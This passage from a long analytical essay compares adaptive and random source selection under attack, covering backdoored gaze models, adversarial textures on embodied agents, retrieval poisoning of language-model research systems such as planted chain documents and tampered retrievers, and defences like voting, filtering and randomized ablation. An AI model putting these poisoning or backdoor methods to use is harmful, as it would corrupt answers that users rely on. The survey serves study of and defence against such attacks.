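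Attackers can also lengthen a visual search. In *Follow My Eyes*, Romero, Ali and colleagues (2026) tampered with models that take a photograph and a request, such as "find the fork", and predict the sequence of points a person would look at. A headset could use the prediction to draw only those areas in full detail. Shah and Raj's R-Blur relied on a similar model.

The attacker either contributes to the training data or supplies a tampered model. In the version meant to waste time, the trigger adds fixations before the search reaches the right object. Altering 540 of 21,622 training examples made this attack succeed on up to 93.5% of triggered inputs. An attack counted as successful if it added more than 11.5 milliseconds, which is a low bar, but the more effective triggers added an average of 177 to 208 milliseconds.

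Another version of the attack was meant to send the gaze to a knife. Romero and colleagues report that it redirected the search in up to 61% of cases when they altered a tenth of the training data. However, they measured the relative drop in how often the predicted gaze ended on the requested object, so a gaze that ended on an empty table also counts as a success. The result shows that the attack makes the model miss the requested object, but not how often the gaze ends on the knife.

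Romero and colleagues did not test any system that acts on these predictions, so the practical harm is unknown. The model also predicts the whole sequence from one photograph and one request, which makes it a single-step selector. Tampering can therefore prolong a search even without feedback from one look to the next.

### Agents that walk through a building

An agent that moves around to answer a question uses feedback, because what it sees affects where it goes next. In an early study, *Spatiotemporal Attacks for Embodied Agents*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2020) placed an agent in a simulated house and asked it questions such as what colour the car was. The agent walked toward the object, guided by what it saw along the way, then answered. The attacker had white-box access and slightly altered the surfaces of objects in the views that mattered most to the answer. The table shows the percentage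 of correct answers when the agent started 10, 30 or 50 steps from the object. MeshAdv is an older attack that does not take the agent's route into account.

| Condition | 10 steps | 30 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 50.2 | 44.2 | 39.9 |
| MeshAdv | 16.1 | 15.3 | 13.1 |
| Attack that uses the route | 6.2 | 4.3 | 3.4 |

In tests of REIN-EAD, the face-recognition system with a moving camera, extra views helped the defender. In Liu and colleagues' tests, the attacker altered several objects at once, so the agent often moved from one altered view to another. The route-based attack also did more damage than MeshAdv at every distance. They did not test an agent that followed a preset route, so the figures don't show whether letting the agent choose its path made it easier to fool.

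### Whether the damage grows with each step

If feedback amplifies an attack, longer searches should suffer more. The evidence for this in the house is weak. The attack left the agent with 12% of its normal accuracy at 10 steps, 10% at 30 and 9% at 50. The relative loss grew slightly, but the absolute loss shrank from 44 points to 37 because the agent's normal accuracy was lower in longer searches.

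A separate attack made the agent stop walking too early. It left the agent farther from the object than usual, by almost nothing on the shortest routes and by 1.76 simulator units on the longest. Without the attack, the agent got 1.86 units closer on the longest routes, so the attack removed nearly all of that progress. The effect was larger on longer routes because there was more progress to prevent, and this can happen without errors building on one another.

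Liu and colleagues also tested an agent whose navigation had no memory of earlier views. The same altered surfaces reduced its accuracy to between 5% and 8%, about the same as for an agent with memory. Remembering earlier deceptions therefore did not cause the failures.

KidnapRAG offers a closer test because Choi and colleagues varied the number of chain-link documents. Averaged over the twelve combinations of system and question set, the attack succeeded 35% of the time with no links and 34% with one. Success rose to 49% with two links, then levelled off, at 51% with three and 48% with four.

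Even that rise may not come from the number of steps. The one-link chain used the second of the four prepared links, and the two-link chain added the first, so the improvement could come from what the first link contains. Separating the two explanations would require running the one-link chain with the first link instead.

The loss in answer quality also levels off with the tampered retriever. Raising the strength of the tampering from medium to high on HotpotQA increased the number of extra searches from about 1.1 to 1.7 per question, but the loss in F1 grew only from 27 to 29 points.

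In these tests, a few steps are enough for an attack to do most of its damage. In bandit theory, the attacker's advantage grows over hundreds or thousands of rounds, but these searches end well before that.

### Limits, restarts and queries fixed in advance

A limit on the number of searches caps the resources the system uses, but it gives less protection against wrong answers. KidnapRAG's shortest version needs only two searches, one for the bait and one for the final document, and it succeeded about a third of the time. A limit of one search would break the chain, but it would also stop the system from answering the question about the film director.

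When the number of searches is limited, an attack that delays the model can also keep it from answering. Xu and colleagues show cases in which the tampered retriever made the model use all five of its allowed searches, and the model then reported that it had found no valid answer. With clean questions, it had answered correctly after one or two searches. Xu and colleagues chose these cases as illustrations, so the cases don't show how often this happens.

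Restarting the search gives the model another chance to avoid the bait. Suppose a system runs three independent searches and accepts the majority answer. If an attack succeeds on each run with probability *s*, it wins the vote with probability

3*s*² − 2*s*³.

Voting would lower KidnapRAG's success rate against Qwen on HotpotQA from 39% to 34%, but raise its rate against Llama from 64% to 70%. These figures assume that the runs fail independently. If the attack succeeds on the same questions in every run, voting would not change its success rate.

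The runs are unlikely to be independent if they share sources. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) describes an attack that depends on this overlap. Research agents often retrieve the same forum pages for many related questions, so an attacker who adds a comment to one of those pages can potentially affect the answers to all of those questions. Rewording the question and starting again may retrieve the same page.

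Liu and colleagues tested something close to a physical restart by altering the objects for one route and then starting the agent at random points elsewhere in the house. Its accuracy rose only from 4–6% to 7–8%, compared with 39–51% without an attack. Restarting with a retriever from a different supplier should work better against a backdoor, because the second retriever would probably not share it.

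Checking documents at each step helped in some cases. Choi and colleagues applied RAGDefender, a filter that removes suspicious documents after retrieval. On HotpotQA, KidnapRAG's success rate fell from 51% to 10% with QwQ and from 23% to 4% with DeepSeek. With Llama it fell only from 64% to 40%, and with Qwen it rose from 39% to 47%. KidnapRAG was not designed to evade the filter, so a version that was might succeed more often.

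When the queries are fixed in advance, the model writes them all from the user's question before it reads any documents, so no document can change what it searches for. The system would never retrieve KidnapRAG's later documents, because they match only the invented subject. A tampered retriever could not prolong the search, but it could still hide evidence or return the cathedral every time. An attacker could also still plant a document for each query.

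If every query is fixed in advance, the model can't use what it learns. A system could compromise by fixing the form of each query and filling in a blank from the documents it retrieves. For example, it might ask "who directed this film?" and then "where was ___ born?". A planted document couldn't add a query, but it could name a director who doesn't exist, and the second search would then find only what the attacker had written about her.

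## The assumptions that reverse the answer

Some of the attackers described so far could add documents, others could only alter part of an image, and a few saw every choice the system made. Much of the disagreement about adaptive selection comes from these differences. A small worked example can show their effect by changing one assumption while holding the rest fixed.

### One hundred sources, ten examined

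Suppose a system has to find out whether a bridge is open, and 100 sources each report an answer. An attacker controls five of the sources and makes all five report the same lie. The other 95 report the truth. The system can pick what to read in five ways:

- Full coverage: the system reads all 100 sources.
- A known preset subset: the system reads the same ten every time, and the attacker knows which ten.
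- A secret random subset: the system draws ten sources afresh each time, and the attacker can't see the draw in advance.
- A selector the attacker cannot influence: the system picks ten by scoring content that the attacker can't change, such as readings from a sealed instrument at each site. The attacker can predict which ten it will pick.
- A selector the attacker can influence: the attacker's sources can always score high enough to be among the ten.

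The table also varies how the attacker gets the corrupted sources and how the reader chooses an answer. The attacker either gets five sources at random, perhaps because their owners had weak passwords, or chooses them after learning how the system selects sources. The reader either takes a majority or accepts the item with the highest stated confidence, which is always a corrupted one if the reader has any. The figures are calculated rather than experimental, and give the percentage of the time that the system fails to return the truth, counting a tie as a failure.

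| What the system reads | Majority, five at random | Majority, attacker chooses | Top item, five at random | Top item, attacker chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Known preset ten | 0.0003 | 100 | 41.6 | 100 |
| Secret random ten | 0.0003 | 0.0003 | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Ten from a selector the attacker can predict but not influence | 0.0003 | 100 | 41.6 | 100 |
| Ten from a selector the attacker can influence | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

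The 41.6% comes from the chance that a random ten avoids all five corrupted sources, which is

(90/100) × (89/99) × (88/98) × (87/97) × (86/96) ≈ 58.4%.

To tie a majority vote, all five corrupted sources must land among the ten, which happens about once in 300,000 draws.

The answer to the main question depends on the column. If the reader takes a majority, replacing full coverage with a selector the attacker can influence raises the failure rate from 0 to 100%. If the reader trusts the most confident item, the same replacement makes no difference, because the attacker wins either way. Replacing the known preset ten with the selector also makes no difference when the attacker chooses the five sources, but it makes a large difference when the five are random.

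The majority figures depend heavily on the attacker corrupting five sources, exactly half of ten. With four corrupted sources, a majority reader does not fail in any row. With six, the attacker wins outright against the selector they can influence. Against full coverage, the attacker needs fifty sources to force a tie.

Ten randomly chosen sources are also a weaker substitute for all 100 than they appear in the table. If the attacker controls thirty sources, a majority vote of all 100 is still always right, but a majority vote of ten random sources fails 13.8% of the time.

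The fourth row describes a selector that is no better than chance at avoiding corrupted sources. If a better selector reduced each corrupted source's chance of being among the ten from 10% to 2%, the top-item reader would fail about 10% of the time instead of 42%. This assumes that the five chances are independent and that the attacker cannot predict or alter the selector's choices.

### Adding sources and choosing which to corrupt

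In the table, the attacker takes over existing sources, but on the open web an attacker can publish new ones. Suppose the attacker adds 200 lying sources to 100 honest ones. Full coverage then loses the vote by 200 to 100, and a random sample of ten fails more than 90% of the time. A preset list of ten honest sources keeps the new ones out, as a list of approved documents would.

If the attacker can't add sources but can choose which existing ones to corrupt, the preset list does badly, because the attacker only has to corrupt sources on it. The preset ten is therefore among the least safe options against this attacker, even though it is among the safest against someone who can add many sources to the pool. A person with a printed patch is usually the kind of attacker who picks targets, because they can't install more cameras in a building but can choose which one to walk past.

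Whether the attacker knows the rule matters as much as whether they have access. If the preset list is secret, the attacker can only guess which sources are on it, and the top-item reader fails 41.6% of the time, as it does with random draws. But once somebody leaks the list or works it out, every future round is exposed, whereas a leaked random draw exposes only one round.

An attacker can learn the selection rule by watching past selections. If the rule is a secret preset list, seeing once what the system read is enough. If each draw is random and independent, the attacker learns nothing about the next draw from past ones. With a selector, the attacker can learn from past choices what scores well, and RIPRAG improved its planted documents by learning which ones worked. As in the bandit problems, an attacker who sees the current draw before acting is much stronger. Here, that attacker can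 corrupt five of the ten sources drawn, which makes the random subset as weak as the known preset one.

### Blind spots and predictable patrols

An attacker can also exploit a preset subset without corrupting anything. Suppose the 100 sources are cameras along a fence, and an intruder stays in view of just one. A preset ten will never detect the intruder if that camera is among the other ninety. A random ten, redrawn each round, has a 10% chance of detecting the intruder in any one round and an 88% chance of doing so at least once in twenty. A selector that follows signs of movement might find the intruder sooner, unless the intruder sets off a decoy elsewhere.

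Research on guarding physical areas treats predictability as a basic problem. *A Unified Framework for Joint Sensor Placement and Scheduling for Intrusion Detection* (2026) notes that an intelligent intruder can learn the sensors' rotation pattern or find recurring gaps, and choose a path accordingly. According to *Network Inspection for Detecting Strategic Attacks* (2017), when an adversary causes the failures in a pipeline network, randomised strategies can do significantly better than sensors that run continuously at fixed places.

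*The Price of Covertness* (2026) models a game between a defender with a limited sensing budget and a vehicle that chooses a route. The defender can either use a fixed split of the budget across several sites or put all of it at one site chosen at random, with each site receiving the same amount on average as under the fixed split. The paper proves that, under its model of detection, the random choice is never worse for the defender than the fixed split and may be better.

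As with random camera movement, the safer strategy in these cases is still a form of fixed sensing.

Airport screening allows a direct comparison between content-based and random selection. In 1999, the US Federal Aviation Administration introduced CAPS, which used profiles to pick passengers for closer inspection. Chakrabarti and Strauss (2002) argued in *Carnival Booth* that this made CAPS less secure than random searches, because a profile tends to give the same person the same result on every trip. Passengers can therefore learn from earlier trips whether they are likely to be searched on the next one, which they can't do when searches are random.

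This argument requires attackers who can observe past selections. If they can't, the same *k*/*n* test applies as for a planted document. If officers search a tenth of passengers at random, a single attacker escapes the search nine times in ten, and a profile that flags attackers more than a tenth of the time does better. *Passenger Profiling and Screening for Aviation Security in the Presence of Strategic Attackers* presents both sides of the dispute. Profiling directs costly inspections at the passengers most likely to attack, but critics answer that attackers can change their attributes and behaviour to avoid being flagged.

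### An opponent who watches the sample

An opponent can attack a random sample more effectively if they can see what it contains before choosing the next item. *The Adversarial Robustness of Sampling* (Ben-Eliezer and Yogev, 2019) studies this case for a stream of items, such as packets passing through a network device. One method it analyses, reservoir sampling, keeps the first *k* items. After that, it keeps item number *i* with probability *k*/*i*, replacing a randomly chosen item already in the sample. The draw ignores the items' content, but the opponent sees the sample after every step and can use it to choose the next item.

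Their simplest attack works against a sampler that keeps each item with the same probability. The opponent first sends the number 0.5. If the sampler keeps it, the opponent makes every later number larger, and if not, smaller. Each new number is the midpoint of the remaining range. At the end, the sample consists of exactly the smallest numbers in the stream, so its median is far from the true one. The attack works almost as well against reservoir sampling.

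Ben-Eliezer and Yogev call this attack "theoretical only", because each number needs one more binary digit than the last. After a million items, the numbers are about a million digits long. They also proved that a larger sample is enough to defeat any such opponent. Suppose the sample must give the right proportion, to within ε, for every category in a collection *R*, with probability at least 1 − δ. Reservoir sampling achieves this if

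*k* ≥ 2 (ln |*R*| + ln(2/δ)) / ε²,

where |*R*| is the number of categories. If the opponent has to fix the whole stream in advance, a quantity called the VC dimension, which is often much smaller, can replace ln |*R*| (with a different constant).

For example, suppose the items are whole numbers from 1 to a million, and the sample has to place every percentile to within 10 percentage points with 95% probability. The formula gives a sample size of 3,501, however long the stream is. For a single category, such as the share of packets that report a fault, it gives 738. Ben-Eliezer and Yogev note that the single-category figure can't be reduced by more than a constant factor even if the opponent can't see the sample. Watching the sample therefore helps the opponent very little when there is only one simple question. *The Adversarial Robustness of Sketching and Streaming Algorithms* (2026) presents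 the reservoir result in much the same form, so the result still appears to be current.

These guarantees are of no use for the ten sources in the bridge example. With *k* = 10, the single-category formula only limits the difference between the sample and the stream to 86 percentage points. A representative sample can also be wrong, because the theorem only limits how far the sample can differ from the stream. If the opponent fills 60% of the stream with lies, about 60% of a representative sample will be lies.

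Ben-Eliezer and Yogev also observe that a deterministic method that works on every stream fixed in advance is automatically safe against an opponent who watches, because the opponent could already have predicted everything the method does. This is consistent with the case against predictable patrols, since a preset subset fails on any stream where the important items are all outside it. A deterministic method has to query every item to give this kind of guarantee, so the observation supports full coverage rather than a small preset subset.

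### How many sensors can lie

The majority columns assume that all the honest sources report the same fact. Real sensors usually measure different things, so a system can't simply count votes. *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks* (Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi, 2012) gives the conditions under which a system can still recover the true state of a physical process, such as a chemical plant. The state changes according to known linear equations. The attacker controls some of the sensors and can make them report any numbers, and the defender doesn't know which sensors are corrupted.

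Take two different starting states of the plant and compare the readings that honest sensors would give over the whole period. Let *D* be the smallest number of sensors whose readings differ between any two such states. Fawzi and colleagues proved that a defender can always recover the state despite *q* corrupted sensors exactly when

*D* > 2*q*.

If two states differ at only 2*q* sensors, the attacker can make their readings identical by falsifying half of those sensors in one state, or the other half in the other state. Nobody could then tell from the readings which state was real.

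Since *D* can't exceed the number of sensors, *p*, the defender can never tolerate corruption of half of them. For almost all systems, the defender can tolerate the maximum possible number of corrupted sensors, ⌈*p*/2 − 1⌉, once there are as many rounds of readings as the state has variables. That is 49 of 100 sensors, or 4 of 10. The sensors don't need to be duplicates, because each one reveals more of the state as the plant changes over time.

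The example therefore needs eleven sources, one more than it has. If the attacker controls five of the ten, no method of combining their reports can guarantee the truth, though the full 100 would have had plenty of redundancy. This applies whether a preset list or a selector chose the ten.

"Almost all" is used here in a technical sense, to mean systems whose equations have no special structure. A real building may have rooms that don't affect each other. If only three thermometers respond to one room's temperature, *D* is at most 3 and the defender can tolerate at most one corrupted sensor, however many sensors the building has. Finding the exact limit for a given system is computationally hard in general.

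The theorem also assumes noiseless readings and a set of corrupted sensors that doesn't change. Fawzi and colleagues justify the second assumption by arguing that taking over a sensor is slow compared with estimating the state. *State Reconstruction Under Malicious Sensor Attacks* (2025) likewise assumes an unchanging set, whose members are unknown but whose maximum size is known. Neither result covers an attacker who can move quickly from sensor to sensor.

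### When honest evidence is scarce

Redundancy can also reverse the comparison between random and adaptive selection. Suppose that only four of 100 sources correctly report whether the bridge is open, three report the lie and the other 93 report nothing. Full coverage gets the right answer by four votes to three. A random sample of ten contains more truths than lies only 27% of the time, mostly because it often contains none of the seven sources that report anything.

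A selector that picks relevant sources does as well as full coverage while reading a tenth as much, because all seven relevant sources fit within the ten. The attacker gains nothing by making the three lies score higher, because they would be selected anyway. To win, the attacker must either add more lies or push true reports out of the selection, as the omission attacks on compressed images did. Content-blind sampling is therefore a poor substitute for a selector when few items matter, even though it is harder to manipulate.

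When the reading budget is limited, the selector's advantage depends on how rare useful evidence is compared with how easily the attacker can make the selector drop it.

### Blocking is easier to survive than lying

An attacker who can only block readings is easier to withstand than one who can falsify them. If the attacker silences *q* sources and the system knows which ones are silent, *q* + 1 sources are enough, because the remaining one reports the truth. If the *q* sources lie instead, the system needs at least 2*q* + 1. With five compromised sources, it needs six under blocking and at least eleven under lying. *Resilient Sensor Placement for Kalman Filtering in Networked Systems* (2020) uses the weaker requirement, defining a fixed placement as acceptable only if at least one sensor survives any attack within the attacker's budget.

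Udupa, Kulkarni and colleagues (2022), in *Synthesizing Attack-Aware Control and Active Sensing Strategies under Reactive Sensor Attacks*, studied blocking as a game between an attacker and an adaptive defender. In their motivating example, a drone has to reach a flag while a cloud drifts about. At each step, the defender chooses an action and a set of sensors to query. The attacker sees the true state and the query, then decides which sensors to jam. The defender bases its next choice on all the states consistent with the readings so far.

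The true state always stays on the list because the attacker can hide readings but not forge them, and the defender knows which readings are missing. One forged reading could remove the true state, so the paper's guarantees don't cover most of the attacks described in earlier sections, in which the attacker supplied false content.

Udupa and colleagues worked through a small example with eight states and five sensors. The defender can query one of four combinations of one or two sensors. Without an attack, the defender can reach the goal with probability one from five known starting states. If the attacker can jam either of two particular sensors, the defender can still do so from all five, but from one of them it has to stop using the query that combines those two sensors. If the attacker can jam any one of the five sensors, the defender can no longer reach the goal with probability one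 from that starting state.

The defender doesn't know the exact state, so it chooses every permitted action with some probability to ensure that it eventually takes the one that leads to the goal. This randomness can't hide the query from an attacker who sees it before jamming.

Udupa and colleagues did not test fixed sensing, but their example is detailed enough to check one case by hand. From the lost starting state, the defender's only action leads to one of four states, and any two of these give different readings at two or more of the five sensors. A defender who queried all five at once could therefore identify the state whichever sensor the attacker jammed, and could again reach the goal. In this example, adaptive querying does worse than full coverage because it reads at most two sensors, not because the attacker influences which ones it reads.

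The defender also has to know that an attack is possible. *Qualitative Planning in Imperfect Information Games with Active Sensing* (2021), an earlier paper from the same research group, uses a game to analyse what an attacker gains when a robot doesn't know its sensors are under attack. Udupa and colleagues describe that robot as mistaking jammed sensors for ones that fail at random.

### Testing suspicious sensors

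An adaptive system can also use its choices to find out which sensors to distrust. *Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks* (Andersson and Dán, 2026) tests this on a simulated cart that balances a pole. The cart has a wheel encoder, a camera and a motion sensor. An anomaly detector raises an alert when part of the estimated state looks wrong, and the system uses the alerts to update the probability that each sensor is compromised. It stops using sensors it considers compromised.

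When the system is unsure about a sensor, it can also probe. It computes two estimates of the cart's state, one with the suspect sensor and one without, then pushes the cart in the way that should make their predictions differ most. The next reading shows which estimate was better.

Andersson and Dán ran 50 simulations of each attack and counted a run as a failure if the pole fell. Without an attack, no method failed. In the longer attacks, all five comparison methods failed every time, while both versions of the new system failed significantly less often. The version that probed did better than the one that relied only on alerts, especially when the attack involved several sensors. In one scenario, when the attack on the encoder ended but the attack on the motion sensor continued, the probing version treated the encoder as reliable again sooner.

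In that scenario, two of the three sensors gave false readings at the same time for two seconds. The theorem by Fawzi and colleagues guarantees recovery with three sensors only when at most one is compromised. The result doesn't contradict the theorem, which covers the worst possible attack, because these errors were constant and started at different times. The system also had readings from before the attack to compare with. This suggests that a history of clean readings can partly make up for having too few uncompromised sensors, at least against an unsophisticated attacker.

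The attacks were scripted and didn't respond to the defence. An attacker who did respond might try to make a healthy sensor look compromised so that the system switches it off, which would turn the defence into an omission attack. The theory behind the probing rule also excludes such attackers. Andersson and Dán show that probing is worthwhile over a middle range of uncertainty, but their model assumes that the defender's choice doesn't affect whether the attack continues. The probing version's thresholds were also tuned on simulated attacks, while the other version was tuned on data without attacks, so some of the difference between them may come from tuning.

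### Many random looks and a vote

A designer who doesn't trust a selector can get some of the benefits of examining less by drawing many random subsets and combining the answers. In the bridge example, a reader that trusts the most confident item is wrong on 41.6% of random draws and right on the other 58.4%. Because the right answer is more common, taking the majority answer over about 330 draws is enough to bring the chance of a wrong result below 1%, even if every contaminated draw gives the same wrong answer.

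Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, turned this idea into a guarantee for image classifiers. Their system keeps *k* random pixels of an image with *d* pixels, hides the rest and classifies what remains. It does this thousands of times and returns the most common label. If an attacker changes ρ pixels, the share of draws that give any particular label can change by at most

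Δ = 1 − C(*d* − ρ, *k*) / C(*d*, *k*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. This is the chance that a draw includes at least one changed pixel. Draws that include none of them give the same label as before, whatever the attacker did. If the top label's share on the original image is *p*, then the label can't change as long as

*p* − Δ > ½.

The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows the method, including the classifier and the value of *k*, and chooses the worst possible pixels. It requires only that the attacker can't see the particular draws before altering the image.

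With 100 sources, smaller draws tolerate more corruption. The following calculations assume that the reader is always right when a draw contains no corrupted source.

| Sources in each draw | Corrupted sources the vote can tolerate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 49 |
| 5 | 12 |
| 10 | 6 |
| 20 | 3 |
| 50 | 0 |

The assumption about the reader becomes unrealistic as the draws get smaller. One source may be enough to learn whether a bridge is open, but one pixel gives almost no information about a photograph. The experiments by Levine and Feizi show the trade-off. In the table, "certified changes" is the largest number of altered pixels for which at least half of the test images are guaranteed to keep the correct label. MNIST consists of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 of small photographs in ten categories.

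| Images | Pixels per image | Pixels kept | Accuracy (%) | Certified changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 5 | 32.32 | None |
| MNIST | 784 | 45 | 96.72 | 8 |
| MNIST | 784 | 100 | 98.75 | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,024 | 75 | 78.25 | 7 |
| ImageNet | 50,176 | 1,000 | 61.00 | 16 |

The defence reduces ordinary accuracy slightly on digits but considerably on photographs. Without it, comparable classifiers score 93.02% on CIFAR-10 and 76.15% on ImageNet. The certificates are also statistical, and in these experiments each holds with 95% confidence. *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization* (2024) notes both limitations when it compares the method with its own.

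In practice, the defence can withstand larger attacks than its certificate guarantees. When Levine and Feizi attacked their MNIST classifier with an existing black-box method, the attack typically had to change 31 pixels, compared with 22 for the best earlier model tested and 9 for an ordinary one. A stronger attack might need fewer pixels, so the true figure is between the certified 8 and 31.

Selecting pixels at random works badly against patch attacks. *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (2020) applied the same method to patches of 5 by 5 pixels. It certified at most 7.58% of MNIST images and 13.28% of CIFAR-10 images. The calculation treats the patch as 25 changed pixels that could be anywhere and ignores that they are adjacent. A random draw of scattered pixels is quite likely to include at least one of them, while a draw that kept a single block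 of the image would often miss the patch. Selection that ignores the image's content therefore also has to suit the attack, even though the attacker can't steer it.

The vote also removes most of the savings that motivate selection, because thousands of small looks together cover practically the whole input. Levine and Feizi used 10,000 draws for each prediction, which is feasible for a small image classifier. For a language model that reads ten documents at a time, even the 330 draws in the bridge example would mean 330 calls for every question, compared with ten calls to read all 100 documents once.
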